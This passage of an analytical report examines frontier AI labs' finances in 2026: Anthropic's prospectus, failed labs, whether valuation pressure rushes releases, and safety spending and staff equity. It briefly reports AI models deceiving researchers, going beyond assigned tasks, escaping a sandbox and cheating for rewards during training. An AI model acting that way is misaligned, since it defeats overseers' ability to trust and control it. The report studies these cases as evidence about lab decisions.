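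Private rounds had revealed even less about costs. The prospectus showed that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, well above the $559 million it had projected to investors in the spring. In the third quarter it made an operating loss, as operating expenses rose by 65% to $17.5 billion while revenue grew by 47%, down from 144% the quarter before. Nolan also found that price cuts on new models and discounts in contracts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, a detail that a press release would probably have left out. Without those cuts and discounts, revenue would have grown by about 52%.

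The first version of the prospectus, filed on 26 October, included results only to the end of June, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and preparing accounts to the standard of a prospectus takes time. Bloomberg had by then reported revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11% for the quarter. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that this report lowered Anthropic's expected value by only about 4%, since investors already knew that its models had done poorly against OpenAI's for a time. A week later the company published slightly higher revenue and a margin of 15%.

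Mowshowitz reads the central business plan in Anthropic's filing as "closing the loop", or using AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. By this account, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On this reading, a buyer of the shares is betting on the company's models becoming good enough to do much of its research, rather than on steady growth in sales of coding tools.

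On 2 November, Anthropic added a warning to its registration statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo's account of *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Rijo notes that crossing the threshold would bring extra safety rules into force.

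Companies write prospectuses more carefully than blog posts because investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them. But the risk of lawsuits also encourages companies to warn about everything that might go wrong, so the passage is better evidence that Anthropic considered rapid acceleration a serious possibility than that the company expected it in a particular month. Investors in the private rounds may have heard similar estimates in confidence.

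The share price doesn't show how buyers reacted to the warning. Faster research could bring in more revenue, while stricter safeguards could delay it. Before the filing, in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes had advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its best models. Two weeks after the warning appeared, investors paid more than the top of the advertised price range. They may have believed acceleration would be profitable, or they may have ignored the warning.

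The prospectus could settle questions about the past, such as whether a run rate was real, but most of the valuation depends on future revenue. PitchBook had already said that "no disclosure can confirm" the $345 billion or more of revenue that it thought the May price required in 2030. Public investors who paid 41% more had better accounts, but they were still forecasting, so their price and the May investors' could both turn out to be wrong even if they agree.

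### Labs that failed or were absorbed

A study of labs that listed or raised money in 2026 leaves out the ones that didn't get that far. Several AI companies that reached valuations of $1 billion or more in 2022 and 2023 have since collapsed, been rescued or lost most of their staff to larger companies. Many of the amounts below come from press reports.

| Company | Private valuation | What happened | Money involved |
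|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $4 billion, June 2023 | Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff in March 2024 | about $650 million |
| Adept | about $1 billion, March 2023 | Amazon hired its founders in June 2024 | about $330 million |
| Stability AI | $1 billion, October 2022 | new investors rescued it in June 2024 | about $80 million of new money |
| Character.AI | $1 billion, March 2023 | Google hired its founders in August 2024, and it went bankrupt in October 2026 | $2.7 billion from Google, then over $32 million at auction |

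Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, had the steepest fall. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December 2026 the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, about 3% of the company's $1 billion valuation. A court still has to approve the bid.

The investors who bought in at the $1 billion valuation in 2023 still did well. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The company used much of the money to buy out its investors at about two and a half times the 2023 price, and the staff who stayed ended up owning most of the company. It was worth almost nothing when it eventually went to auction, because its value had been in a few researchers and their work.

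Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, shows that a headline valuation may have little to do with what investors get back. Microsoft paid it $650 million, about a sixth of its $4 billion valuation. Yet press reports said that investors would get back slightly more than the roughly $1.5 billion they had put in. Much of that would have had to come from money Inflection hadn't spent. Like investors in other young labs that hold a lot of cash, they had more protection than the valuation suggested.

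Private investors' prices did a poor job of separating the AI labs that succeeded from those that failed. In May 2023 investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion, and a month later they valued Inflection at the same amount. Inflection lost most of its staff within nine months. Anthropic listed at about 370 times its 2023 valuation, although its early shareholders gained less because the company had issued so many new shares. Even with the failures included, private investors in AI labs didn't do badly on average, because the gains from one Anthropic can cover the losses from a great many Inflections.

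## Whether valuation pressure speeds up releases

Investors have valued frontier labs at prices that only years of fast growth could justify. Critics, including some of the labs' own staff, worry that the need to deliver this growth leads managers to release models without proper testing. This worry depends on four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A high valuation assumes fast growth | Prices that make no sense if growth is slow |
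| Growth depends on putting better models on sale | Revenue that rises after releases and stalls when a lab falls behind |
| A missed target makes it more expensive to raise money | Investors who offer less after disappointing results |
| Managers shorten testing to avoid missing targets | Documents or testimony linking a cut in testing to a target or a funding round |

The claim about growth is hardly in doubt. Anthropic's valuation at its November listing requires something like $590 billion of revenue in 2030.

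The connection between models and revenue is looser. OpenAI's growth picked up after it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and Anthropic's slowed in the third quarter. According to Mowshowitz, people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models during that quarter, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But Opus 4.8, one of the unpopular models, came out in May, in a quarter when Anthropic's revenue grew 144%. Rolfes estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while businesses that have built Claude Code into their software pipelines can't easily switch. By that estimate, a lab that delays a release by three months loses 16% to 29% of its benchmark lead, and probably a smaller share of its customers.

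A shortage of computing capacity can also hold back sales, however good the models are. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A lab that is short of capacity gains less from releasing another model early.

Investors will probably offer less when results disappoint, but a lower valuation makes raising money only slightly more expensive. In October 2026, after investors objected and AI companies' shares fell, OpenAI cut the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Raising $30 billion at the lower valuation would have meant selling about 2.3% of the company instead of 2.1%, a difference worth roughly $3 billion. The cut also took $150 billion off the paper value of existing shares. Executives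 and staff who own those shares therefore have a much stronger reason to protect the valuation than they would if it affected only the cost of raising money.

Evidence about testing has to come mostly from inside the labs, because outsiders rarely know how long a lab planned to test a model or why it changed the plan.

### What a delay would cost

Suppose a late model pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by three months. For investors who want a 15% annual return, the company's $1.49 trillion listing value would shrink by 3.4% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15^0.25), or about $51 billion. This overstates the cost of delaying one model, since the older ones would keep selling. Even this overestimate is less than half of the 7.8% that Anthropic's shares lost in 17 minutes on 4 December.

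If a rival used those three months to permanently take a tenth of Anthropic's future profits, shareholders would lose about $149 billion, nearly three times as much. A high valuation makes any delay look expensive in dollars, but the threat from competitors makes it expensive relative to the size of the company.

A lab also needs enough cash to delay a release. Sharma (2026) recommends in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that boards have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including the computing bills that would continue. Anthropic could easily afford such a delay, since its computing commitments for the year after September 2026 come to about $17 billion per 90 days and it held $131 billion even before it listed. OpenAI has less room because it had an operating loss of more than $10 billion in each of the second and third quarters.

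The US government provided a rough test of these sums in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had submitted its draft prospectus earlier that month, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the measure. The models returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. In July, investors were trading Anthropic's shares at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. There were few trades and the interruption was short, but it evidently didn't ruin the company's valuation.

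### Reports of rushed testing

The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to complete a new set of tests for catastrophic risks within one week to keep the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. One person involved said a week had been enough to finish the tests but admitted the timing was tight. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful.

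The date suggests that OpenAI was thinking about Google, which opened its annual developer conference the next day. OpenAI's last share sale, a tender offer, was three months earlier, and its next funding round was more than four months away. A successful launch may have helped with that round, but a launch in June or July would have helped too.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

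OpenAI released o3 about two weeks after announcing its funding round at a $300 billion valuation, so the hurry can't have been meant to win over those investors. Part of the money still depended on a corporate restructuring, but not on a new model. The number of days spent testing is also an imperfect measure of how thorough the testing was. Automation lets testers do more in a day, and a small upgrade to a familiar model may need less examination than GPT-4 did.

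Google is a useful comparison because its AI lab doesn't hold funding rounds. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, which it published about three weeks later. Critics accused Google of the same kind of haste as labs that do hold them, although its parent company earned most of its money from advertising and didn't need to sell shares to pay for the model. Google said that the first version was experimental and that it had tested the model internally.

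People inside the labs also tend to mention competitors. The State of AI describes Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and has since left. Coxon said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

### Exceptions for rivals' releases

Several labs' safety policies take competition into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

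Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework contains a broader exception. Google may base its decision to adopt the framework's measures on whether other labs adopt similar ones. Google argues that some of these measures do society little good unless every lab with comparable models applies them.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its commitment to pause. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Sharma explains that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer now decide whether the company's risk assessments and release plans are adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' systems, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees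 have no financial stake in the company, must also explicitly approve the report.

None of these policies allows a lab to relax its safeguards because it needs money. They are good evidence that labs expect rivals to influence their safety decisions, but not direct evidence about valuations. Financial pressure could still affect how a lab applies its policy. Someone at the lab has to judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and an executive about to miss a revenue target has a reason to decide that they aren't.

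### Models that labs held back

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos in spring 2026 suggests that a high valuation does not force labs to put their best models on general sale. The model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. In April, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to find and fix flaws in important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company's valuation still rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

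Holding Mythos back may have been good business, though. Anthropic's advances in cybersecurity were attracting business customers at the time, and calling a model too dangerous to sell openly draws attention to those advances. The company was also short of computing capacity that spring and might have struggled to provide the model to everyone, and it had other new models to sell. So a lab can restrict its best model and still more than double its valuation, but it's unclear whether the restriction hurt Anthropic commercially. Anthropic also didn't expect its lead to last, and warned that within 6 to 12 months many other companies might have similar models and might release them without such safeguards.

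OpenAI probably gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. People expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

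OpenAI was seeking funding at the time. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* described early talks about a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. Two days after OpenAI confirmed its decision, The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reported that the company wanted at least $30 billion. *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reported that it also hoped to secure investors' support before Anthropic listed in mid-November. If executives had cared only about the valuation, they could have released the model or kept quiet about its problems until the round closed.

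The decision hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because customers already had plenty of new models. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a few weeks later. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI did lower its asking price in October, but reports didn't attribute this to the missing model.

A bad release can also lower a lab's valuation. Rolfes told Morningstar that failures by AI agents could cost Anthropic's investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs and damaged trust among business customers. The same applies to OpenAI, which would have been selling an agent it knew to be deceptive. Valuation pressure may therefore make labs more cautious about harm that would quickly become public and be easily traced to one lab. It is more likely to encourage haste when the harm is remote or could equally have been caused by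 other labs' models.

### Funding dates and release dates

The next table lists seven rounds for which OpenAI or Anthropic announced a valuation, with the latest major model the lab had released by then.

| Round | Valuation | Latest major model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 October 2024 | $157 billion | o1-preview, 12 September | 20 days |
| Anthropic, 3 March 2025 | $61.5 billion | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | 7 days |
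| OpenAI, 31 March 2025 | $300 billion | GPT-4.5, 27 February | 32 days |
| Anthropic, 2 September 2025 | $183 billion | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August | 28 days |
| Anthropic, 12 February 2026 | $380 billion | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | 7 days |
| OpenAI, 31 March 2026 | $852 billion | GPT-5.4, 5 March | 26 days |
| Anthropic, late May 2026 | $965 billion | Claude Opus 4.8, late May | a few days at most |

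Six of the seven rounds came within four weeks after a release, but this could be chance, because both labs released a major model roughly every six to eight weeks, depending on what counts as major. With a release every eight weeks, any given date has a 50% chance of falling within four weeks after one, and at least six of seven rounds would do so by luck about 6% of the time. With a release every six weeks, the chance of at least six matches rises to 26%. The four-week cutoff also makes the pattern look stronger, because only four of the rounds came within three weeks after a release.

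Even if releases do cluster just before funding rounds, that wouldn't show that fundraising hurried the models. The weeks after a successful launch are a good time to raise money, so a lab may schedule the round around the release. To distinguish the two, outsiders would need to know whether models released just before a round had less testing than the lab's other models, or launched earlier than planned. Labs don't publish enough about their plans for anyone to check.

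If competition causes the hurry, labs should rush when a rival is about to launch something, whether or not they need money. If valuation pressure causes it, labs should rush before they sell shares, and those with the least cash should rush most. GPT-4o and Google's late safety report both fit the competition explanation better. In September 2026, OpenAI needed money more than Anthropic did and had a funding round under way, yet it cancelled a release.

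Valuation pressure and competitive pressure are hard to separate completely, since investors pay for a lab's chance of beating its rivals. OpenAI's wish to secure investors before Anthropic's listing involved both. But the public evidence that competition shortens testing is much stronger than the evidence that valuations do.

### The argument over slowing down

In 2026 the labs began to publicly discuss slowing down. On 5 June, a few days after submitting its draft prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). It wanted the leading labs to agree on a way to do this together. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic thought a pause by one lab would accomplish much less.

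OpenAI did slow down on its own for a time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting other systems. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI also said it was slowing the release of new models. Yet it launched GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks later. A pause in training does little to delay models that a lab has already trained. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui noted that agreement could be difficult.

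Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for labs to coordinate their pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also planned to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic will bring in these evaluators regardless of what others do, but won't slow frontier development on its own.

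Sharma found that the prospectus still allows Anthropic to delay a model's release, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use, case by case. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company will sound more normal to investors. If so, the share sale influenced how Anthropic described its plans, which is weaker evidence that valuation pressure speeds up releases than a change in the plans themselves would be.

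*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. According to these sources, many staff no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want training to stop. People with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This is the most direct public testimony about financial pressure, but it concerns what staff expect executives to do rather than a release that executives have already rushed.

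OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. It also pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Some people at the labs still favour keeping the strongest models internal and giving customers only products that draw on them. A lab could then keep increasing its revenue without releasing its best model. This would weaken the link between valuations and release dates, but the risks would remain inside the company.

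In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that every lab promise not to exceed a given level of capability until it could understand and monitor its models well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as one of the measures. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better.

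Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

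Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubted that perplexity alone would be a good basis for a limit. Labs measure it after the first stage of training, so it leaves out everything a model learns later through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan thought that labs could easily game the measure, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That could make matters worse, because Mills reports that models trained this way get better at cheating to earn their rewards.

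The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* is less charitable about such proposals, arguing that a lab gives up nothing by calling for coordination, whereas launching models and filing to list shares are real commitments. OpenAI's pause and its cancelled model count against the strongest version of this criticism, although only OpenAI knows how much it gave up.

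A shared limit would also ease competitive pressure more than valuation pressure. If every lab waited three months, none would lose customers to another, and the cost to Anthropic's shareholders would be closer to $51 billion than to $149 billion. That cost would still give them a reason to oppose the limit. OpenAI plans to list in the first half of 2027, so it may have to decide whether to accept a limit while it is asking the public to buy its shares.

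## Safety budgets and staff shares

Safety research costs a lab money every year, while shelving a model loses it some sales for a few months. A high valuation could help fund the research, because a lab that sells shares at a good price has more to spend. But it could also lead the lab to spend the money on whatever raises revenue fastest. No frontier lab seems to publish its safety budget, so outsiders can't compare budgets to check either effect.

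### What the labs disclose

Anthropic's prospectus comes closest because it breaks down the company's costs. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists the main ones for the first half of 2026, when operating expenses were about $17 billion.

| Cost | Amount | Share of operating expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 53% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion | 19% |
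| Personnel | $3.15 billion | 19% |
| Everything else | about $1.7 billion | 10% |

Safety researchers' pay is included in the personnel figure and the chips they use are included in the computing figure, but neither is listed separately. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the computing went to serving customers and most went to research and development. But research and development includes both training the next model and checking whether it is dangerous.

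Suppose Anthropic's research used $6 billion of computing in six months. If safety took 2% of that and 10% of personnel costs, Anthropic spent about $0.4 billion on safety. If safety took 10% of the computing and 25% of personnel costs, the figure was about $1.4 billion. These percentages are invented, but the published cost categories are compatible with both estimates.

Other labs disclose less. OpenAI has filed no public accounts, and Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger companies that don't report safety spending separately. Anthropic's published measurements of how it divides its computing power don't cover staff.

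Outsiders have tried counting people and papers instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence in its approach to safety. He told Fortune that August that about 30 people there had worked on the risks of very advanced AI and that nearly half had left. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of all AI research articles were about safety.

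These counts are a poor measure of spending. Labs keep some of their research private, and one paper may need a laptop while another needs thousands of chips. Staff numbers are also becoming less informative. Nolan quotes Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company tells investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far any lab is from spending at least a third of its research budget on safety, the target that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

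### What counts as safety work

Even a lab that wanted to publish a safety budget would have to decide what to include. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the company's safety research as having "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", and gives this as the reason for keeping it in-house.

The overlap between safety research and product development is older than Anthropic. Researchers worried about AI's long-term risks helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used a similar method to build ChatGPT, the product behind much of its valuation.

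Some kinds of safety work are much easier to sell than others:

| Work | Why a purely commercial lab might pay for it |
|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions and admit uncertainty | Customers notice the difference at once |
| Blocking help with cyberattacks or weapons | It reduces lawsuits and the risk of a ban |
| Testing whether a model deceives its developers | Businesses won't trust a deceptive agent with their systems |
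| Finding ways to control AI far more capable than people | It has little value to customers today |

A lab that counted every row could report a safety budget many times larger than a lab that counted only the last row, without doing any more work. The commercial part is probably growing, too. Deception used to be a mostly theoretical worry, but by September 2026 it was part of the reason OpenAI had lost a product, GPT-6.1 Astra.

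A budget also measures only effort. Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI made the best-documented promise of safety spending. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

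In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. These sources also said the company never made clear whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, the team might still have been on schedule when OpenAI dissolved it that month, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike resigned the same month. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

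US senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would keep the promise. The company replied that it had always intended the 20% for safety work across the whole business, not for one team. Altman repeated the commitment in August 2024 on those terms, which are much easier to meet because teaching ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests would presumably count. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures that would let anyone check whether it has kept the commitment.

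Growth would have made the promise less significant anyway, because it was tied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a fifth of the mid-2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later (20% ÷ 27 = 0.7%).

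OpenAI's later commitments are harder to compare. In February 2026 it promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. That equals about two hours of its 2025 costs. The resources it moved to safety in August 2026, when it paused frontier training, may have been worth far more.

### Whether high valuations pay for caution

The labs have a serious argument that raising a lot of money helps safety. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study it, and building them costs billions of dollars. Anthropic made this case in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), while acknowledging that work at the frontier could speed up the race. A rich lab can also delay a release or refuse a customer, whereas a lab running out of cash may not be able to.

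Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, found that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June.

Anthropic could have afforded a promise like OpenAI's. It spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If two-thirds of that went to research, setting aside a fifth of research computing for safety would have cost about $1.3 billion, or $5.3 billion over a year. The yearly figure is 4% of the $131.7 billion it held in June. Anthropic needs much of this cash to back its computing contracts, but lack of money probably isn't what limits its safety research. Chips are scarcer than cash, and Anthropic can't use the chips its safety teams occupy to serve customers or train its next model. Short-term replacements are expensive.

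Investors' money does seem to have let Anthropic afford to risk a government contract for the sake of caution. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. The Pentagon contract at stake was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic raised $30 billion that February, and its valuation had more than doubled by late May.

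A lab that depended on that contract might have given in. But the dispute may still become expensive for Anthropic, which warns in its prospectus that customers could delay purchases or demand extra protections. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals court panel upheld the designation in September.

Critics reply that labs put computing and products first. Anthropic's accounts support the claim about computing more clearly than the claim about products. More than half of its operating expenses went to computing, most of it for research. But the company also spent slightly more on sales, marketing and partnerships than on all its personnel, a category that includes far more than safety researchers.

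A lab can also spend far more on safety without giving it a higher priority. According to Josh You, Anthropic's computing bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If safety had received 5% throughout, its computing budget would have grown from about $22 million to about $2 billion a year. That would be a large gain if the research produces methods that work on any model. But if each more capable model brings new dangers, safety's share of the budget matters more, and that would still be 5%. A high valuation lets a lab buy both more safety research and more capability, so the argument for high valuations depends on which grows faster.

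Safety's value as a selling point encourages spending on only some kinds of safety work. Businesses pay for reliable models, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to fund the work in the upper rows of the table above. Customers are unlikely to pay extra for research on controlling future systems, and investors who expect a return within a few years have little reason to ask for it.

### What staff shares do

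The shares labs pay employees normally vest over several years, so employees earn them gradually and lose the rest if they leave. Anthropic's share-based pay rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, for a workforce of about 5,300 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). That averages about $415,000 per person in six months.

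A rising share price makes it expensive for staff to leave. Someone who received $1 million of Anthropic shares at the February price of $259.14 would have held about $3.2 million worth at the November listing, after adjusting for the share split. If half had not yet vested, resigning would have cost them about $1.6 million. This helps a lab keep its researchers, including those who disagree with how it handles safety.

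Shares probably give ordinary employees less reason to hurry a launch than they give executives. One engineer can hardly move the price of a trillion-dollar company, whereas executives decide when to release models and own many more shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), so their holdings averaged about $20 billion each.

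A 1% fall in the share price costs each founder about $200 million on paper. If they honour their pledges, only $40 million of that would come out of money they plan to keep, which weakens their personal reason to protect the price. But Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Wealth can also make staff more independent. Someone who has sold several million dollars of shares can resign over a safety dispute without needing another salary. Unsold shares in a private lab have the opposite effect, because the company decides who can sell and when. When nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023, many were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer. Anthropic's staff should be freer from spring 2027, when they can sell most of their shares on the stock market.

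### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used its control over shares to discourage former employees from criticising it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned as part of their pay. Company documents also let OpenAI exclude people from tender offers, which would have left them with no practical way to sell their shares.

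Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's valuation had roughly tripled between April 2023 and February 2024, so someone with the same shares had about three times as much money to lose by refusing, which gave the company more leverage.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published details of company documents that contained such terms and carried Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban bound both sides.

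The threat could have silenced former employees even if OpenAI never carried it out, and nobody can count the criticisms they kept to themselves. Fortune's report on the 20% promise appeared in the week when OpenAI dropped the clause, and the *Washington Post*'s report on hurried tests of GPT-4o followed about seven weeks later. The timing may be unrelated to the clause, because several safety researchers had just resigned. But if a lab's former staff could lose their shares for complaining, their silence is weak evidence that all is well.

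### Donations from lab shares

Valuations also create wealth that staff and companies can give away, some of it to safety research outside the labs. Anthropic matches employees' donations, adding three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge and one for each that newer staff pledge. About half of its employees take part.

The match caused the $2.0 billion charge in Anthropic's third-quarter accounts. Anthropic pays in shares rather than cash, so the other shareholders bear the cost by owning less of the company. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, therefore treats the programme as an expense for investors as well as a windfall for charities. TechCrunch estimated that the match would eventually total $53 billion at $95 a share. That would be about 560 million shares, or 3% of the company.

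The next table converts the estimates that Canelakes gives for Anthropic's donations to the listing price of $83.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has set no timetable |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Staff can't sell or give away most shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | It depends on the staff pledges |
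| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | The founders can withdraw it |

A small fraction of this money would transform the funding of independent safety research. Rough estimates put philanthropic spending on AI safety at a little over $100 million a year around 2024, and 1% of the amounts in the first three rows would pay for more than a decade at that rate. But the donors may have other priorities, and Pollard describes charities in fields from global health to animal welfare preparing to ask for some of it. Money that staff put in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement, could also take years to reach charities.

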